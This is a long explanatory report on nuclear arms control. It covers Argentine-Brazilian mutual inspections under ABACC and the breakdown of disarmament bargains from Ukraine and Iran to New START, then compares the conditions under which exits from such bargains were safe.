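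Although Brazil had not changed its mind, Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, the plant that worried Brazil most, and Sarney went in July 1987. That September, before Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium too, Sarney sent Ambassador Rubens Ricupero to Buenos Aires with a letter for Alfonsín. Ricupero thought Brazil's success helped the talks. Brazilian nuclear officials had resisted any limits while they were behind, and now, as he put it, "we had tied the game". In April 1988 Sarney showed Alfonsín the enrichment plant at Iperó, in São Paulo state, overruling the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, who feared that one visit would lead to demands for more. The two presidents also turned the working group into a permanent committee that met every 120 days. In November Sarney toured Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza.

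A president's tour of a plant verifies very little, because a government with a second, hidden plant could have arranged the same tour. The visits resembled Osgood's method of small concessions, with Argentina usually moving first and able to stop. The visits also made secrecy harder to defend at home. Once the Argentine president had been inside Iperó, the Brazilian navy had a weaker case for keeping Argentine technicians out.

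Both countries elected new presidents in 1989, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Collor in Brazil. Foreign observers feared that they would undo all this, but the presidents went further. In September 1990 Collor sealed the shaft at Cachimbo and told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. In November he and Menem agreed that their countries would keep common accounts of nuclear material and inspect each other's facilities. The two countries' 1991 treaty also bans peaceful explosions, on the grounds that nobody can tell a peaceful device from a military one.

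| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 July 1991 | Menem and Collor sign the bilateral agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico |
| 12 December 1991 | The agreement comes into force and creates the joint inspection agency, ABACC |
| December 1991 | Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA sign a four-party agreement on inspections |
| 4 March 1994 | The four-party agreement comes into force |
| May 1994 | Both countries bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, into force for themselves |
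| February 1995 | Argentina joins the NPT |
| 1998 | Brazil joins the NPT |

Both countries were therefore open to full inspection before either joined the NPT. After rejecting the treaty for more than twenty years, they first accepted nearly all its obligations in an agreement they had written themselves.

### Why they put an agency in between

The idea of mutual inspections was much older than the agreement. In 1974 a West German diplomat, whose country wanted to sell Brazil reactors, proposed a South American inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on the European agency Euratom. Brazil was not interested. In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, suggested that the two countries renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other. Brazilian officials dismissed this as a private citizen's idea, but the Argentines liked it and kept returning to it.

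In 1990 the experts drafting the common rules expected the two national nuclear commissions to carry out the inspections. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who took part and now heads ABACC, recalled their surprise when the presidents announced a separate organisation. If a Brazilian government inspector had reported uranium missing in Argentina, the two governments would have been in a dispute. A joint agency's staff would first treat the same finding as a technical question. A Brazilian safeguards expert compared the agency to cotton placed between two crystals to keep them from chipping.

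The agency was also meant to give both countries some protection from the IAEA, because many Brazilian officials suspected that international inspectors would steal industrial secrets. This was Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proof and secrecy, although the secrets were mostly commercial. Inspectors from a neighbour with a programme of similar size were easier to accept, partly because the neighbour also had plants to protect.

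### How ABACC works

ABACC is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country has its own national authority, which collects accounts from the plants and passes them on to ABACC. Common rules set out how plants must measure, record and report their nuclear material. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the basic principles are part of the treaty, so changing them means amending it, while ABACC can update the detailed procedures. A separate manual applies the rules to each plant.

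A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians governs the agency, so neither country can outvote the other. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a secretariat of only twelve professionals, six from each country, and eleven support staff at its offices in Rio de Janeiro. An Argentine and a Brazilian alternate each year as head of the secretariat. The two governments split the costs equally, but the report does not include the budget.

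Most of ABACC's inspectors have jobs in the nuclear sectors of their own countries. At the end of 2024 its list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, and it called up 55 of them during the year. Borrowing inspectors keeps the agency's costs down and gives it people who know how such plants run. Each inspects only plants in the other country. Their employers also have an interest in knowing whether the neighbour is cheating.

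The arrangement would not protect against the two countries cheating together. Some American and West European observers worried in the 1980s that they might build a bomb jointly. The four-party agreement addresses this risk by giving the IAEA the right to take its own measurements and reach its own conclusions. By June 1994 the IAEA and ABACC had begun to make almost all inspections together, and they share cameras, detectors and measuring equipment. Of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, 47 belong to ABACC. Marzo recalled that it took about three years to convince the IAEA that ABACC, a small new agency, could do serious technical work.

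In 2024 ABACC covered 75 facilities, 50 in Argentina and 25 in Brazil. It carried out 112 inspections and another 61 visits to check that buildings still matched their declared design. Inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina, partly because Brazil was moving used fuel from its Angra 2 reactor into dry storage, which required them to be there almost continuously from April to September. ABACC found no sign that either country was breaking the agreement. Gonzalez and colleagues count more than 3,500 ABACC inspections since the agency's creation.

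### One inspection, from the call-up to the report

When ABACC inspects a Brazilian fuel factory, it sends Argentine inspectors and arranges the visit with the IAEA. The factory's staff usually know they are coming, but 17 of the 112 inspections in 2024 were unannounced, 15 of them in Brazil. Other visits come at short notice on random dates.

In *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures*, Nicolás describes how the agency audited a plant's books in the 1990s. Before the trip, ABACC's software printed forms listing every change in the plant's stock that Brazil had reported since the last inspection. At the plant, the inspectors compared the ledger with supporting documents, such as shipping papers and operating logs, then checked that the opening balance matched the one previous inspectors had verified.

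The inspectors then calculated how much uranium the plant's ledger should show. For example, if the last inspection found 2,000 kilograms, and the plant has since reported receiving 500 and shipping 300, they expect 2,200. If papers at the plant show that another 100 kilograms arrived last week, too recently to be in any report, they expect 2,300. If the ledger shows 2,280, they have a 20-kilogram discrepancy to explain. The inspectors had to classify every discrepancy as an ABACC typing mistake, a rounding adjustment, a change not yet due for reporting, a late report or correction, or unresolved.

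Because balanced accounts do not prove that the uranium is there, the inspectors also count and weigh containers, measure radiation from outside them, take samples for laboratory analysis, check the seals and review the camera recordings. In 2024 they made 1,581 measurements without opening containers, and attached 1,265 seals across both countries.

At the end of the visit, the plant or the national authority signed a form and kept a copy. The signature covered only the ledger's opening and closing balances. Inspectors could not sign or copy the ledger. They then travelled to Rio de Janeiro to write their report before going home, because ABACC wanted to settle every doubt while it could still question them. Its permanent staff reviewed the report and told the national authority the result. Nicolás adds that discrepancies stayed on a monthly list until someone resolved them.

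If the secretariat finds a discrepancy it cannot explain, it can report an anomaly to the commission. The commission then informs the country concerned, which must correct the problem. After a serious breach, the other country may suspend or end the agreement and notify the United Nations, though neither country has ever done so. The procedure has never been used for a deliberate diversion, so nobody knows how well the four commissioners, two of them from the accused country, would handle one.

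### Why did the rivals cooperate?

Scholars disagree about how dangerous the rivalry was, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015). One group sees a real security dilemma, which eased when a weakened Argentina, having nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978 and lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, had to seek terms with a stronger Brazil. Another group holds that the two countries never feared each other very much. The newly opened archives favour the second group, since Spektor finds nobody on either side who seriously expected the other to get close to a bomb soon. If that is right, the success of mutual inspection is weaker evidence that it would work between bitter enemies, although it did have to survive a secret plant, a spy flight and a false explanation.

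The cooperation began under generals, who settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, so democracy, the most popular explanation, was probably not the original cause. Democracy fits the later steps better. A Brazilian president who depended on the army refused inspections in 1985, and a directly elected one accepted them in 1990. But the Cold War ended and money ran short in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the change elections caused.

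The diplomats' work began before democracy returned. They were used to opposing the nuclear powers' rules together at the United Nations and the IAEA, and they arranged the advance letters of 1983 and 1987. But they could not secure an agreement by themselves. Drafts before 1980 failed, and a Brazilian proposal of 1984 was withdrawn.

Scientists had been in touch even longer. Many had trained together in Europe or the United States. Jorge Cosentino, who ran Argentina's Atucha reactor, showed it to a delegation from the Brazilian War College in 1974 and argued that cooperation would answer foreign suspicions. Marzo recalled that the people who wrote the common rules in 1990 already knew each other from a training course, which must have made a year of technical drafting easier. But the scientists also had an interest in keeping their programmes alive, and their contacts continued through the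 1970s without changing how either government handled inspections.

Resentment of outside pressure best explains why the two countries began to cooperate. A 1978 American law cut off nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. The United States also stopped supplying uranium for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru, and Argentine officials later gave this as their reason for enriching uranium in secret. Brazil similarly complained that the United States had interfered with its nuclear purchases from West Germany. The two governments had more to fear from Washington than from each other, and cooperation made both harder to isolate. Resentment explains the inspections less well, because it could equally have led the two countries to join in refusing all inspectors. American diplomats eventually helped by accepting that mutual inspections might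 be good enough, and the United States paid for some of the training.

Economic integration came too late to explain how the cooperation began. Trade between the two countries was modest in the 1970s, and the treaty that founded Mercosur, their common market with Paraguay and Uruguay, dates from 1991, the same year as ABACC. Economic trouble seems to have mattered more. Both countries had high inflation and heavy debts, their finance ministries saw the nuclear programmes as a waste that also scared off investors, and Menem and Collor had won office by promising to repair the economy.

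Nicholas Wheeler thinks trust between Alfonsín and Sarney mattered, as it did between Reagan and Gorbachev. Alfonsín and Sarney had no language in common and met only occasionally, but Sarney's adviser Ricupero called their friendship sincere. It probably affected how fast the two countries moved toward cooperation more than whether they did. Former officials doubted that Neves, who was more suspicious of Argentina, would have moved as fast as Sarney.

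### A hidden centrifuge, a submarine and a missing protocol

Brazil's wish to protect its technology caused an open dispute with the IAEA in 2004. As it prepared to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, it put panels around the centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the uranium, so that inspectors could not see them. Brazil said it was guarding a valuable design. Sceptics suspected that it was hiding where the design came from, and Mallea and colleagues report that the secret programme of the 1980s had acquired centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe. Later that year the two sides agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and valves around the machines without a full view of the machines. This lets inspectors track the uranium going in and out, which is the main thing they need to know. Brazil now wants to reduce its imports of enriched uranium. Sechkin (2026) reported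 in November, in the article *Восполнимый уран* in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, that the basic design for a larger Resende plant was due in 2026.

A nuclear-powered submarine raises a harder problem, because inspectors cannot follow its fuel out to sea. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for uranium used in naval reactors but does not specify them, and Brazil opened talks about them with the IAEA in 2022. ABACC already inspects plants connected with the navy's reactor. *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros* (Correia, 2026) reported in August that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had promised more money while visiting Iperó, where workers are assembling the reactor. The submarine is 13 years late and the navy needs another 194 million dollars a year, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov,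 2026), so the negotiators have time to agree on the procedures.

Both countries have also refused the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997 after its failure in Iraq. It requires states to report more about their nuclear industries and lets inspectors visit places other than declared plants. About 140 states have one in force, but in 2025 Argentina and Brazil still did not. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil rejected any further obligations until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, and both governments argue that ABACC already gives enough assurance. In 2011 they won a concession from the main exporters of nuclear technology, which agreed to accept membership of a regional inspection system in place of the protocol when selling enrichment equipment.

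Without the protocol, it is hard to verify that each country has declared everything, as it was in South Africa. Neighbours who work in the same small industry may hear of a secret plant sooner than officials in Vienna would. But Brazil hid the purpose of the Cachimbo shafts from Argentina for four years after newspapers found them.

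## What happened when disarmament bargains broke down?

Argentina chose not to challenge Brazil's false story about its test shafts, and their bargain survived. Other bargains ended in war or a return to arming. Inspectors sometimes missed cheating, but more often governments abandoned the bargain for reasons that better inspection could not have changed.

| Bargain | Who broke or left it | What monitoring had found by then |
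|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | Russia, which seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 | Ukraine had handed over every warhead |
| Libya, 2003 | Nobody broke a written promise, but NATO bombed Libya in 2011 | The nuclear programme had ended |
| Iraq, 1991 | Iraq hid weapons work at first; the United States invaded in 2003 | Inspectors saw no revived nuclear programme |
| North Korea, 1994 | Both sides | American intelligence detected secret enrichment |
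| Iran, 2015 | The United States in 2018, then Iran from 2019 | Iran was complying when Washington left |
| Naval limits, 1922–1936 | Japan, which gave proper notice | Some cruisers were too heavy |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia, according to NATO; the United States then withdrew | American intelligence detected a banned missile |
| New START, 2010 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 | Washington saw no large breach |

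### Ukraine: warheads without launch codes

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. It included 176 intercontinental missiles with about 1,240 warheads, and bombers that could carry several hundred more. It also included thousands of short-range weapons, which Russia took back by May 1992. Ukraine took over command of the missile crews that year, but the launch codes stayed in Moscow. Ukrainian leaders said they could block a launch from their territory, but they could not order one.

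Many specialists conclude that Ukraine could not have used or kept the nuclear weapons it gave up. It had no plant to make warheads or do the regular maintenance they need, and Soviet engineers had designed the missiles to reach America, not a neighbour. Others reply that Ukrainian firms had designed some of the missiles and guidance systems, and that their engineers might have bypassed the locks on the weapons within a year or two. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because nothing else would reliably hold off Russia.

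Mearsheimer was right about the danger. But Ukraine probably could not have held a usable arsenal through the 1990s, though nobody can rule it out. It would have had to break into the weapons while Moscow watched, and in Powell's model such a rapid shift in power tempts a rival to strike first. It would also have lost Western aid while its economy was collapsing.

In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for reactor fuel and American money. On 5 December the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to put economic pressure on it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these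 promises. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The last warheads left in June 1996.

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend the meeting. President Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country and vetoed the Security Council resolution against the invasion. The United States and Britain, which had promised little more than consultation, sent weapons but no troops.

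The IAEA did not verify the destruction of Ukraine's weapons, according to *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019). This did no harm, because nobody seriously disputes that the warheads are gone. But the political bargain failed. Ukraine had given up weapons it could not easily get back in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time.

### Libya: a programme for better relations

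Libya announced in December 2003 that it had been working secretly on a nuclear bomb. It had bought uranium, enrichment equipment and weapon drawings abroad, despite belonging to the NPT. Kelley believes that the American invasion of Iraq prompted Libya to give up a programme that was failing anyway. Libya had also been trying for years to escape sanctions, so the invasion was probably not the only reason.

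The verification went well. British and American teams removed documents and equipment, and the IAEA had access beyond what its agreements with Libya required. Two inspectors from nuclear-armed states, cleared to see bomb designs, studied the drawings and then looked for workshops that could have built the device. In 2008 the IAEA declared the nuclear questions settled. Chemical disarmament was less complete. After the government fell, the new authorities revealed several hundred shells filled with mustard agent that Libya had never declared.

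In 2011 rebels rose against Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO bombed his army for seven months, and rebels captured and killed him in October. NATO governments had never promised not to intervene in a civil war, so legally nobody broke the disarmament bargain. North Korea nevertheless declared within days of the first air strikes that the West had disarmed Libya to attack it.

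Kerr notes that Libya never acquired the ability to make nuclear weapons, so the programme it gave up could not have protected Gaddafi in 2003. Eight more years of work probably would not have changed that, given how badly the programme was going, though this is uncertain. But a ruler considering disarmament may care more about how Gaddafi died than about how little his nuclear programme had achieved.

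### Iraq: a clean inspection that nobody in Washington believed

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council let inspectors visit any site without notice and stop any vehicle. Iraq concealed what it could, but by the end of 1992 the inspectors had destroyed or removed most of its nuclear programme. They left in December 1998 after Iraq had cut back its cooperation. When they returned in November 2002, Iraq cooperated extensively, and Kelley says they thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme existed. In early March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search teams found no programme either.

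Bayes' rule helps to explain why the report changed so few minds. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that a hidden programme exists, and thinks inspectors would miss one 40 per cent of the time. After a clean inspection it should still be 78 per cent sure:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.36 / 0.46 ≈ 0.78

If Washington thought inspectors would miss a programme only 5 per cent of the time, its confidence that Iraq had one would fall to 31 per cent after they found nothing. Iraq's early deceptions and the four years without inspectors had raised Washington's initial suspicion and lowered its trust in the inspectors. The inspectors wanted to keep looking for some months to address these doubts, but Washington did not wait.

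### North Korea: a freeze in one place and cheating in another

Before there was a disarmament bargain, the IAEA caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium work. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

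Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States agreed to arrange two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until then. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations. North Korea did not have to explain its past plutonium work until much of the first new reactor was finished, so the dispute that had started the crisis went unresolved for years.

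IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed that the freeze held for eight years. The rest of the bargain went badly on both sides. Oil shipments often came late, Congress disliked paying for them, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea was secretly buying enrichment equipment through the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who also supplied Libya. The purchases violated its 1992 agreement with South Korea, which it had promised in the Framework to carry out. American intelligence found the purchases; the inspectors had no right to search outside the declared sites.

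American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002. Washington and its partners stopped the oil in November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving the NPT. It then separated plutonium from about 8,000 stored fuel rods, which held enough for around five bombs, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The American decision to stop payments ended the one part of the agreement that was working, the inspectors' guard over the plutonium. The plutonium could have been made into a bomb within months, while the enrichment work was probably years from producing one. Defenders of the decision say that continued payments would have rewarded cheating. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that he had been looking for a way to shatter the Framework, so the discovery of the enrichment work was also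 an opportunity for those who had never wanted the agreement.

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new deal, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. It has carried out five of its six nuclear tests since then. The IAEA monitors the nuclear program from outside the country, mainly with satellite images.

### Iran: a deal that passed its inspections

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran for 15 years to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. American officials estimated that these limits and others on centrifuges would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, giving other governments more time to respond. Iran also had to apply the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, and tell the IAEA about new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

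President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In his address, he objected to the deal's "sunset provisions", under which limits on enrichment would end after 10 to 15 years. He did not accuse Iran of violating the agreement, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'* (2018). The IAEA confirmed the next day that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Inspectors had earlier reported that Iran had twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a reactor material, and Iran corrected both excesses.

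Iran kept to the limits for about a year. From July 2019 it exceeded them in steps, arguing that the agreement let one party stop performing when another did. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. Inspectors reported these steps, though they lost track of centrifuge production after Iran removed cameras in 2022. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Governments knew what Iran was doing, but they could not agree with Iran or with each other on terms for ending it.

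On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly over old undeclared nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026), and the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to monitor its enriched uranium stockpile. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

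The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum that Trump and the Iranian president signed on 17 June. In it, Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all sanctions, and the two sides had 60 days, which they could extend, to settle the rest. Fighting resumed within two weeks. By 7 December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

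Almost nothing has replaced the lost inspections. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Flatoff (2026) reported in the spring that Iran had also threatened to leave the NPT. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian bomb, since enrichment plants are hard to replace. But it also left inspectors unable to locate uranium they had previously measured, and gave Iran a strong reason to keep its location secret.

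### Battleships, 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total battleship tonnage of the five largest navies, those of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. A second treaty in 1930 extended limits to smaller warships.

The naval treaty system broke down when Japan left it. Many Japanese officers resented a ratio that made their navy permanently smaller than America's, and they gained influence over the government after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 and walked out of the talks on a new treaty in January 1936, after the others refused it parity. A few cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, but that did not destroy the system. British naval engineers found that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the limit when it put into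 Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty without Japan, with a clause that let them build bigger ships if an outsider did. They soon used that clause. In 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in a dry dock at Kure. The next year it began a sister ship, the *Musashi*, on a slipway at Nagasaki hidden behind huge rope curtains. Foreign navies did not learn the true size of the two ships' guns until after the war. Watching shipyards from outside had been enough while Japan accepted limits, but it became much less reliable once Japan worked hard to hide a ship.

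### The missile treaty of 1987 ends

The INF Treaty broke down over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned. American intelligence officials later said that Russia first flew the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but kept those flights under 500 kilometres, short of the banned range. By their account, the tests together gave Russia a mobile missile that it knew could fly farther than the treaty allowed.

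Russia denied the charge, and in January 2019 it showed journalists and diplomats what it said was the missile's canister and gave the range as 480 kilometres. Washington called the display useless, because nobody can judge a missile's range from its canister. Russia complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO members backed the American finding, but Washington published little of its evidence, so outsiders had to take it largely on trust.

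The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019, partly to answer China, which had never joined and had built up a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as the one in Romania. The test made Russia's complaint that the Romanian launcher could fire such missiles seem more plausible.

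Intelligence detected the Russian missile, but the right to inspect under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, and there was no procedure for both sides to examine the evidence together and settle the dispute. An earlier or clearer discovery might not have saved the treaty, though, because Washington spent five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance and failed. No agreement has replaced it. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it declared that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

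### New START runs out

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, until the pandemic halted the visits in March 2020. In August 2022, Russia refused to let them resume.

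In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts his conditions for returning, which were an end to American support for Ukraine and arms talks that included Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States stopped in return. American officials still judged that Russia had made no large move above the limits, though it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. They reached that judgement without inspectors, which suggests that satellites and spies can detect a large breach, but they could no longer be sure whether a small one had occurred.

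New START could be extended only once, and the United States and Russia had already done that in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Washington wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals.

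The United States and Russia could now add warheads quickly because both kept spare ones in storage, as the earlier treaties also allowed. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, though this would take considerable time and money. Adding perhaps 400 to 500 on submarines would take many months, and loading bombers would take days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries added as many as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. A government that sees some of these preparations may find it hard to tell whether its rival plans a modest increase or the largest possible one.

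Each side now has only its own intelligence to detect this, and the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites expired with the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement under which the two sides would keep the old limits, resume notifying each other of changes, and check launchers by satellite. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. The proposal would be much better than the present arrangement, but it would leave the fastest way of breaking out of the limits largely unmonitored.

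Neither government has adopted it. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported on 16 November 2026 that the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible. Four days later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, told reporters, including the agency's, that a meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders might become a starting point, but that there was no reason to expect formal talks.

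## Which conditions made some exits safe?

In most of the bargains that broke down, inspectors or spies knew roughly what was happening, so good detection cannot by itself explain why some exits were safe. Former officials and scholars have proposed other explanations, which come down to seven conditions:

- Threat eased: the danger that the weapons were meant to meet had shrunk before the bargain.
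- Leader decided: a national leader chose the change, instead of having it imposed from abroad.
- Weapons lost value: they had become useless, or cost more than they brought in.
- Countable: the other side could count what the bargain limited.
- Small steps: the parties gave things up in stages and could stop if the other side cheated.
- Slow breakout: a return to the forbidden activity would take longer than the other side needed to respond.
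- Safe afterwards: nobody attacked the side that gave something up.

| Case | Threat eased | Leader decided | Weapons lost value | Countable | Small steps | Slow breakout | Safe afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits on missile defence lasted 30 years |
| Soviet retreat, 1986–91 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | The Cold War ended and the Soviet Union dissolved |
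| South Africa, 1989–93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No bombs since |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1980–94 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inspections continue |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Russia invaded |
| Libya, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | NATO bombed, and the government fell |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | The United States invaded |
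| North Korea, 1994 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | North Korea built bombs |
| Iran, 2015 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The deal collapsed, and war followed |
| Naval limits, 1922 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Japan left in 1936 |
| New START, 2010 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Expired in 2026 |

These entries are judgements, and the opposite judgement would be reasonable for several of them. For Ukraine, "breakout" means Russia's return to force, because Russia was the side that broke its promise.

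### Does the threat have to ease first?

Stumpf, who oversaw the dismantling of South Africa's bombs, concluded from the experience that a state that armed against a threat, real or perceived, may disarm once the threat is gone. He adds that pressure from a distant great power helps only up to a point, and that neighbours have to settle their own quarrels first. South Africa and the Argentina-Brazil pair are the only cases in which the threat had clearly eased beforehand, and both results still stand.

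The rule is less secure than this suggests. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers and concluded that the threat was remote even when the country built its bombs. If fear of attack only partly explains why South Africa armed, the end of that fear probably only partly explains why it disarmed. Stumpf can answer that an imagined threat counts too, but that makes the rule hard to test, because outsiders often treat disarmament itself as evidence that a government felt safe.

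The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons in 1972, in the middle of the Vietnam War, so a broader version of the rule, that rivals can do this only after hostility has faded, is wrong.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, which they later reduced to one. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet silos.

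The weeks before the summit were tense. North Vietnam, supplied by the Soviet Union, had launched a large offensive on 30 March. American bombers then accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, and Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018), Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that the summit could not be the primary consideration. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (2006) titles its chapter on those weeks "Summit in the Balance". It also credits the agreements signed in Moscow with starting the détente of the 1970s, so here the limits came before most of the relaxation.

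In *The 1972 Moscow Summit*, Pulcini stresses how little the Interim Agreement required of both sides, which helps explain why they signed. It did not require reductions or limit bombers or the number of warheads. Verification was also easy to accept, because each side used its own satellites. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* lists promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide launchers from them, but no procedure for dealing with a breach. When the five-year agreement expired in 1977, the two governments announced two days apart that they would keep to its limits.

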